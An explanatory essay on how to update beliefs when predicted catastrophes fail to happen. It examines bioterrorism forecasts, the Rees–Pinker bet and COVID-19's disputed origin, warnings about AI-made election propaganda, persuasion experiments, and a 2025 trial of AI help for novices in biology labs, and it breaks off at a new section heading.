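With a constant hazard, her forecast falls from 48% to 37%. It would stay at 48% only if the danger had grown enough during the quiet years to raise the five-year chance of an attack, if the threat is real, from 60% to 78%. A person can therefore become less confident that a threat exists and still reasonably forecast a higher chance of attack, but she has to give a reason other than the missed deadline for thinking the hazard is rising.

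People who call an attack "overdue" assume something like the last row of the table. The letter, if it is in the desk, has to be in one of eight drawers, so each empty drawer makes each remaining one more likely to hold it. That reasoning doesn't carry over to terrorists, because they do not have to strike within a fixed number of years.

Several missed deadlines in a row have a larger effect. If our forecaster thought a real threat had a 60% chance of striking in each of three successive periods, and all three passed without an attack, her belief that the threat was real would fall from 80% to 62%, then 39%, then 20%. The calculation holds only if the periods don't overlap. Allison's ten years from 2004 and the commission's five years to 2013 do overlap, so a critic who counts them as two failures counts the shared years twice. The two forecasts also covered different events, because Allison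 meant a nuclear attack on America and the commission meant an attack with any weapon of mass destruction anywhere.

The commission's condition matters too. Suppose our forecaster thought governments were as likely to act decisively as not, and that decisive action would cut the chance of an attack from 60% to 20%. If the threat was real, the chance of an attack by the deadline would then have been only 40%, and the quiet years would leave her belief at 71% rather than 62%. This adjustment is fair if she decided in 2008 what would count as decisive action; otherwise, she could explain away any quiet period by saying that governments must have done enough.

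### Rees against Pinker

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity.

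The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* (2024) quotes Rees's original case. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He feared "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses as much as he feared organised terrorists, and he thought governments would enforce rules on biotechnology no better than they enforce drug laws. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which he wrote with his opponent, Rees adds that building a nuclear weapon takes conspicuous special equipment, whereas biotechnology is small in scale and has many legitimate uses. Biotechnology was also getting cheaper. The project that produced the first draft of the human genome had a budget of $3 billion, and within about 20 years sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. Rees did not dispute the improvements that Pinker had documented, but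 he compared them to gains in a financial market, where one crash can wipe out many good years.

Pinker replied that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, and that this distorts the odds they give. He said predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false, including the warnings that computers would fail at the start of 2000. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous pathogen. He also argued from precedent that an extreme and narrowly defined kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to happen.

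The argument from precedent is right that the prediction was very specific. It required a human cause, a million casualties within six months and a start before 2021, and each requirement made it less likely to come true. The earlier record was also reassuring about ordinary attempts. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters killed five. An attack on the scale Rees described would have caused more than a thousand times as many casualties as either.

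Precedent is much weaker evidence about the danger Rees had in mind, because the abilities that worried him had only recently begun to spread. Most of the twentieth century therefore provides no test of them. Pinker agreed that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that extreme ones are unlikely but not astronomically so. Natural epidemics had already killed millions, so the only unprecedented part of the forecast was that people would cause such an epidemic, by malice or by accident.

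The terms of the bet also make it hard to infer how likely Rees thought a catastrophe was. Someone betting at even money purely for profit would take his side only if they thought a catastrophe more likely than not. But $400 for charity is a small amount to risk to draw attention to a danger, and Rees "fervently hoped to lose".

### The disputed origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties. The Spectator gives at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. By late April, when 211,533 deaths had been recorded, Ostertag (2020) was already asking in *All We Have Is Each Other* whether the pandemic was a bioerror and which man had won the bet. Rees had excluded natural pandemics, so COVID-19 would count if the virus had escaped from a laboratory but not if it had jumped naturally from animals to people. Wuhan, where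 the outbreak began, has an institute that studied coronaviruses.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) explains that neither of them had expected such an ambiguous event, so they had written no precise rules for deciding it. They eventually adopted a question from the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory.

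The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as No, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. This result is very weak evidence about where the virus came from. Matt Ridley, who wrote the Spectator article and believes in a laboratory leak, went through the 11 agencies and expected none of them to give a probability either way. Most had expressed no view, one belonged to the Chinese government, and Public Health England no longer existed. If there was only a 5% chance that two of them would blame a laboratory when one was responsible, the No result lowers the odds of a leak by about 5%.

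Both men's opinions had moved against the bet's result. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted in favour of a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Pinker therefore expected to win the bet even though he thought it more likely than not that Rees's prediction had come true.

Others who have studied COVID-19's origin still disagree. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters put the probability of a natural origin at 74%. In January 2025, weeks after the bet's new deadline, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency reached this view by reanalysing existing intelligence and still considered both explanations plausible. The CIA had low confidence in its judgment, according to a US intelligence memo from the same month quoted in *The Lab-Leak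 Memos* (Hart, 2026), a newsletter post that favours the laboratory explanation. The FBI and the Department of Energy also leaned towards a research-related incident, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal source.

In June 2025 an expert group advising the WHO concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested a natural spillover of SARS-CoV-2. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, and China had not shared all the data the WHO had requested, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. The US government released more documents in June 2026, but American agencies still had no definitive conclusion, according to *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026).

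Another pair of bettors had a clear winner because they bet on the result of a poll. *Open Thread 446*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a bet on whether two more years of evidence would move superforecasters towards the laboratory-leak theory. The superforecasters still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate, and the blogger won $250,000. He admits that he was betting at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds, and on how rarely decisive evidence appears so long after an event, as on the science.

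Someone who cannot tell whether a predicted event happened can still update her belief by averaging over the two possibilities. Suppose someone was 80% sure that biotechnology posed a real danger of a catastrophe on this scale, and thought that the danger, if real, had a 60% chance of causing one by the end of 2020. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, her belief rises to 100%. If it did not, her belief falls to 62%. If she gives a laboratory origin a 25% chance, roughly what the superforecasters left for all non-natural origins, her belief falls to 71%. If she gives it Pinker's 60%, her belief rises to 85%. Whether she ends up more or less worried after the deadline therefore depends on how likely she thinks a laboratory origin is.

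The prediction was harder to learn from because it combined terror and error. The dispute is about a possible accident. No terrorist attack caused anywhere near a million casualties by the end of 2020, so for bioterrorism alone, the deadline passed without the predicted event.

### Why bioterrorism has been rare

One explanation for the absence of a major bioterrorist attack is that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. Rees and Pinker agree that governments, and terrorists with specific aims, have reason to avoid a weapon whose spread nobody can predict. Both writers instead fear a loner who does not care who dies. Pinker multiplies the number of people who want mass death by the fraction of them able to cause it. If 1,000 people had the wish and one in 10,000 of them had the ability, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.1. If the ability spread to one in 100, the expected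 number would be 10, even though no more people wanted to kill.

If we know how many people are able to carry out a major attack, the absence of attacks also limits how common the motive can be. Rees thought a million people might have the ability by 2020. If he was right, the rule of three implies that one year without a major attack puts the yearly rate of successful attacks below about 3 per million capable people. If only 1,000 people had the ability, the limit would be about 3 per 1,000. Rees's estimate, if correct, is therefore a reason to think that very few capable people would attack.

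A second explanation is that the work is too difficult. The strongest evidence is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained scientists and several years to work. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to cause mass illness with biological agents and apparently harmed nobody. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. To use invented figures, suppose a group like Aum would succeed nine times in ten if the task were easy and one time in ten if it were hard. Its failure would then favour "hard" by 9 to 1. Counting each failed attempt as separate evidence would overstate the case for "hard", because the same people may have been repeating the same mistakes.

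Aum's failure is good evidence about what a well-funded group could do in the 1990s. It is weaker evidence about later decades if the group failed for lack of skill, because better tools and training, possibly including AI systems that advise on laboratory work, could make up for that lack. Rees points to published research in which expert teams altered or rebuilt dangerous viruses. That research shows that the feared mechanism is physically possible, but not that a loner could repeat the work. Rees and Pinker note that a single evil genius rarely achieves a technological feat, and that complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replies that one success could be too many.

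The third explanation is prevention. Police and intelligence services may have stopped attackers early, and controls on laboratories may have kept dangerous material away from them. If so, the quiet years are no reason to relax these precautions. The commission recommended stronger ones, including federal registration of all high-containment laboratories in the United States and common international standards for biological security.

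These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the motive is rare and the number of capable people is steady, the hazard should stay roughly constant, and our forecaster's 37% for the next five years would be about right. If skill was the obstacle and is becoming easier to acquire, the hazard is rising and 49% might be closer. Better prevention would lower her forecast towards 18%, and neglecting prevention would raise it again.

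These explanations should also leave different evidence. If few people want to carry out an attack, there should be few plots of any kind. A shortage of skill should leave failed attempts like Aum Shinrikyo's, and successful prevention should leave arrests and seized laboratories. The known cases are few and mostly unsuccessful, which fits a combination of rare motive and difficult work. Prevention is harder to judge from outside, because intelligence services often keep foiled plots secret and precautions that deter people from trying leave no plots to count.

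Laboratory accidents need a separate estimate because they require no motive and involve people who already know how to work with pathogens. A leak from a Soviet military laboratory killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Rees and Pinker mention a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey that caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock in 2007. Neither disease spread from person to person, so neither leak came close to causing a million casualties. Rees counts many hundreds of laboratories that study or modify dangerous pathogens. The risk of an accident that large depends on how many of these laboratories handle pathogens that can spread between people, and on how well they contain them.

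## Repeated warnings about AI-made propaganda

Unlike the bioterrorism forecasts, most warnings that AI will flood politics with convincing lies have had no date by which they could be checked. People have repeated them with each new generation of software since 2019, and the elections that followed have passed without the predicted disaster. Sceptics conclude that the danger was imaginary, while people who gave the warnings can answer that the software was not yet good enough. Each side may be right about a different part of how such propaganda would work.

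### The staged release of GPT-2

In early 2019 the American AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI published only the smallest version at first, partly because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce misinformation. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It planned to publish the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months unless malicious use or a partner's findings persuaded it not to.

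When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely if models wrote more reliably and coherently.

This report of non-occurrence was careful, but it was weak evidence about the danger. The only outsiders who had the largest model by then were OpenAI's partners and anyone who had built a copy, so the nine quiet months hardly tested it. Direct tests of the mechanism were more informative. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for one less than half that size. OpenAI took the largest model's small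 gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that the model could already produce such material, whether or not anyone was using it.

### What people faked in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was amplifying it. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the first "AI election", with voters swamped by deepfakes, which are synthetic images, recordings or videos of people doing or saying things they never did.

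The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked these fears in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies or wrong answers from chatbots, and many were ordinary campaign material. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. The other 39 were meant to deceive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that photo editors or voice actors could have produced similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most in each case.

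Most people who made deceptive content did not use AI. The News Literacy Project documented misinformation about the American election and found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

The database records fakes that somebody noticed and doesn't measure how many voters believed them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that its total could be low because the problem was small or because the list is incomplete. A list by the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, has 133 entries. Still, a flood of deepfakes would have been hard to miss, so the lack of any record of one is strong evidence that it didn't happen. It is much weaker evidence that there weren't a few excellent fakes that nobody recognised.

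A phone message using a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. It became the year's most famous deception, partly because nobody repeated it. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

Penalties like these may explain some of the restraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. It contrasts this explanation with others, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, that emphasise the quality, cost and distribution of deepfakes. The difference matters for forecasting because creators who held back out of caution could change their minds without any advance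 in the technology.

### The midterms of November 2026

By 2026 many American campaigns had done so. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a backlash from the media and the public, but it sees signs that this is changing. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted at least 164 adverts made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By the last weekend before the vote on 3 November, it had found close to 300 adverts and more than $187 million in spending. In 2024 it had identified only about $50,000 of such spending, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

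The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers look for news reports, disclaimers and visual signs of AI, which some adverts may lack. Only 27% of the 220 adverts found by 11 October carried a disclaimer, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the researchers describe adverts ranging from realistic deepfakes of famous politicians to slight visual enhancements that viewers might not notice.

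More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists judged that the adverts had not been decisive, partly because many were absurd. One showed a Senate candidate and other prominent left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse. But nobody had measured the adverts' effect, and Republicans might have done even worse without them. To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar voters who had and had not seen the adverts.

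The imbalance in spending is still useful evidence. If AI advertising gave a large advantage, the Republicans, who had nearly all of it, should have done better than expected. Instead, Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that Democrats outperformed the polls. Voters' discontent with the Republicans could have hidden a modest effect, but probably not an overwhelming one.

### Four links between a fake and a result

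Propaganda changes an election result only if someone makes persuasive content, gets it in front of voters, and changes what enough of them, in the right places, believe or intend to do. If an election passes with no noticeable effect from propaganda, any one of these steps may have failed.

The elections of 2024 and 2026 left little doubt that people would use AI to make large amounts of realistic material. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that distribution was the bottleneck, since AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute. American campaigns got past this in 2026 by buying advertising. Covert foreign operators had more trouble. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

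An Iranian operation had more success. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes how operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI detected the operation. Most of the stories concerned relations between Iran and the United States, so they were a weak test of whether such methods can change votes.

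On the third link, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people mostly accept misinformation that fits what they already believe. More misinformation then competes for the attention of the same partisans and converts few opponents. Rumours after the 2026 vote are consistent with this. Open Measures saw many posts alleging fraud, which faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. The rumours spread widely, but their appeal seems to have depended heavily on what a trusted leader said.

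Neither election did much to test persuasion by conversation. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. People who ask chatbots about politics mostly want facts, such as the date of a vote, and seldom ask whom to vote for. The answers they get are also not necessarily meant to persuade.

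### Persuasion experiments

Experiments can test the third link without waiting for a campaign to try it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

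The human persuaders included tournament winners chosen from more than 1,000 online workers, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
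| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

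A fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results weaken two of the sceptics' arguments. Kapoor and Narayanan showed that people could have made the fakes of 2024 cheaply without AI, but a campaign could not cheaply hire enough people to hold millions of conversations. They also thought it would be extremely hard to get opponents to believe false claims. In the experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% with the human groups. But the experiments used policy proposals, not outright falsehoods, and people may be less willing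 to switch parties than to change their view of one policy.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments a median of ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before the election or keep talking to them.

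A chatbot would also have to persuade people to talk to it. Participants in the experiments were paid, and their conversations with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) included the cost of reaching voters in its simulations, and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, the $187 million spent on AI adverts would have persuaded between 2.5 and 3.9 million people. But the study concluded that campaigns probably could not yet expose people to chatbots on a large scale, and that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat at the time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models with real campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be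 a powerful alternative to them.

These effects might not be visible in election results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of voters had a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot and that 3 in 100 of them switched from one party to the other. The margin between the parties would move by 0.12 percentage points, too little to notice in a landslide. If 30% of voters had such conversations, the margin would move by 1.8 points, enough to decide many close races. The danger depends as much on how many voters talk to the chatbots as on how persuasive the chatbots are, and few voters talked to them in 2026.

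### The limits of detection

Investigators looking for AI propaganda may also fail to recognise it. OpenAI built a detector in 2019 that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest GPT-2, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If 1 post in 100 were machine-written and such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, only 16% of the posts it flagged would be machine-written. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones.

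OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models grew. Ahmed reports that in 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Private conversations are even harder to monitor, because they leave no public adverts for researchers to count.

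Poor detection makes it less likely that we would have noticed a real danger by now, but how much less likely depends on the harm. A covert operation that influences a few thousand people might never be discovered. If AI propaganda had shifted 5% of voters in one direction, the election results should have looked strange even if nobody had identified a single fake.

### Scott Alexander's defence of repeated warnings

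The blogger Scott Alexander defends people who keep warning of something that has not happened yet. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* he imagines a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

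Alexander concludes that a warning of the form "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" has not failed each time nothing happens. He applies this to the war in Ukraine. Some commentators argued that because Russia had not responded with nuclear weapons to earlier deliveries of Western arms, people who feared escalation had been proved wrong. Suppose we give even odds to two theories, one in which each new type of weapon carries a 2% risk of a Russian nuclear strike and one in which it carries none. After three deliveries without a strike, the probability of the first theory is:

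0.98³ ÷ (0.98³ + 1) = 48.5%

Alexander makes the same argument about a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models slightly larger than the biggest then in existence. Critics said that earlier, smaller models had turned out to be safe despite similar fears. Alexander thinks this repeats the mistake of the patient who assumes a higher dose is safe because lower doses were.

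Alexander does not defend every repeated warning this way. Some risks must rise with age, dose, provocation or capability. Fidel Castro was bound to die at some age, and any drug is toxic at a high enough dose. Other risks have no such trend, and for these Alexander imagines a pundit who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Nothing makes this more likely each time, so people should start with a probability and change it only when they get new evidence.

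### Testing the argument

The Ukraine calculation is sound and corrects a common error, but the warning remains credible only because the stated risk is small and the deliveries are few. If the first theory had put the risk at 30% per delivery, three uneventful deliveries would have lowered the theory's probability from 50% to 26%. Even at a 2% risk, 35 uneventful deliveries would lower it to 33%.

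The calculation also uses the same 2% for every delivery, so it leaves out the rising risk that makes the drug example persuasive. Suppose instead that the doctor thinks the lethal dose is equally likely to be in any of five ranges: up to 100 mg, 100 to 250, 250 to 500, 500 to 1,000, or above 1,000.

| Dose the patient is about to take | Chance that this dose kills | Chance that the lethal dose is 1,000 mg or less |
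|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 20% | 80% |
| 250 mg | 25% | 75% |
| 500 mg | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 mg | 50% | 50% |

As in the search for a letter in a desk, each dose the patient survives can give the doctor reason to worry more about the next one, while making it less likely that the drug is lethal at any dose the patient plans to try.

All of this assumes that a threshold exists. For drugs, centuries of toxicology support that assumption. For AI, Alexander supports it by saying it would be surprising if systems in the year 2500 still could not hack important targets or help terrorists. That is a reasonable claim about AI in general, but it does not show that any particular harm has a threshold. Someone who says that AI propaganda will eventually decide elections needs a separate argument.

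Alexander accepts that confident forecasters should lose trust quickly. If the pundit puts the chance of dictatorship at 90% per election, and a listener thinks it is 0.00001% but trusts both views equally, the listener's combined estimate starts at 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, that estimate should fall to about 0.09%. A pundit who had said 2% would have lost very little credibility.

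The warnings about propaganda differ in the same way. Someone who gave an 80% chance that AI would visibly overturn each of the American elections of 2020, 2024 and 2026 has done badly. If we treat the three elections as independent tests, the actual results were more than 100 times as likely under the forecast of a rival who said 5% each time. OpenAI warned in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as models improved. That warning has lost much less credibility, since by 2026 Iranian operatives were placing machine-written stories in real newspapers. Kapoor and Narayanan also deserve credit for saying in advance that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. Many other warnings, such as the World Economic Forum's, included no probability, so it is hard to judge how far they failed.

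Alexander's doctor analogy also assumes that the patient's tolerance stays the same, whereas societies can adapt as the technology improves. One voter told KPBS that all he remembered about the AI adverts he had seen was that they were clearly fake, and such suspicion is a defence. AI companies now look for influence operations, and rival campaigns can use the same tools to answer each other. If these defences improve as fast as the technology does, AI-made propaganda may never become dangerous to society.

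Defences can also fall behind. Only about 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, and not all of these require a disclaimer. CNA reports that the US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and that Meta and other social media companies had cut safety staff in recent years. A Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 viewers would be unable to tell AI adverts from others. The safe elections so far are weak evidence of what would happen if models improved while these protections weakened.

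### Which kind of risk propaganda is

The ability to make persuasive material has clearly been improving, as Alexander's argument requires, but it does not seem to have a sharp threshold. In the persuasion experiments, the effect rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each additional claim added less than the one before. The AI gained about four points when it went from about 12 claims to 37. If the pattern continued, another four points would take more than 100 claims in one conversation, which few people would sit through. Better models might find another way to persuade, but these results suggest a gradual increase with diminishing returns.

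The reach of AI-made propaganda depends less on the quality of the models than on money, the rules of social media platforms and whether voters want to talk to campaign chatbots. It could stay low for years and then rise quickly if chatbots became people's usual source of political news. There is no reason to expect the effect on who wins to grow steadily, because it depends on how close the race is and whether one side has much more persuasive power than the other.

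AI propaganda is therefore only partly like the drug. Warnings that it will become more capable have repeatedly been right, but a warning that it will decide the next election is closer to the pundit's prediction and needs evidence about the propaganda's reach and the balance between the parties.

Some researchers now think the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. The communication scholar Saifuddin Ahmed made this argument to CNA. Once people know that fakes exist, politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as fake. These concerns may well be right, and Kapoor and Narayanan also regard such dismissals as a real danger. But the earlier claim was that large numbers of voters would be deceived, and quiet elections should still lower confidence in that claim. Anyone who makes the new claim should say how much trust they expect people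 to lose, and by when, so that surveys can test it.

The most useful evidence about persuasion by conversation would come from an election in which campaigns used chatbots to talk to a large share of voters and let researchers withhold the conversations from a random group. If that group voted the same way as the voters who had the conversations, that would be strong evidence against the danger, even if the technology had kept improving.

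## A trial of AI help in the biology laboratory

Researchers can test propaganda during an election that is going to happen anyway, but they can't test bioterrorism by letting people attempt it. They have to choose a step that an attacker would need to complete, test it with low-risk materials, and judge what the result implies about the other steps. Bioterrorism has probably been rare partly because laboratory work is difficult, so the main worry about AI is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a task from using an AI system.

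In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, and nobody knew whether such a model would let beginners do laboratory work that they could not do with a search engine.

### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube. The 77 people in one group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before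 learning which group they were in.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Three core tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure. After the study, but before they knew who had used AI, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task to allow for the limited material they had supplied.

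The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
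| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

### What a trial of this size could find

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main measure, which is a weaker claim than no difference. They would have called a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as favourable to AI less than 5% of the time. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to meet that threshold. Twelve successes, more than twice as many as without AI, would still have been "no significant difference".

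The power of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. It corresponds to q, the chance that a real danger would have become apparent by now. The researchers had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would give 90% power to detect that difference. The actual rates were far lower in both groups. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion (a rate of about 12% with AI) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%).

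Even these figures may overstate the trial's ability to detect a difference, because the exact test used on its results is stricter than the usual approximation when few people succeed. Under that test, if 6.6% of people complete the sequence without AI, about 22% would have to complete it with AI for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suppose someone had thought AI was equally likely to have raised the rate to 22% or to have had no effect. The chance of a statistically non-significant result is 20% if AI raised the rate to 22% and about 95% if it had no effect, so she should lower her probability of the large effect from 50% to 17%. If she had instead compared no effect with only a doubling of the odds, the same result would lower her probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%.

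### What the result excludes

The counts are more informative than the lack of a significant difference. If 27% of beginners could complete the sequence with AI, as the median forecaster in a companion survey had expected, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. The upper end of the 95% interval for the completion rate with AI is only about 13%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not help even a quarter of such beginners complete these tasks in eight weeks.

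The trial is much less informative about whether AI multiplied participants' chances of success. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. If two more people with AI had succeeded and two fewer without it, the completion rate would have been twice as high with AI.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which let them use the many partial successes. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test they had committed to beforehand.

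Other results also suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to reach all but one. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. That result is less impressive because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

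A modest gain on each task can become a large one over a sequence. If three tasks were independent and AI made success on each 1.4 times as likely, it would make completing all three 2.7 times as likely. In practice the tasks aren't independent, because the same people tend to do well on several of them. In the Bayesian model, AI made completing the whole core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A sceptic can fairly cite the trial against claims that AI had already made laboratory skill unnecessary, but not as proof that AI was useless.

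### What the trial did not test

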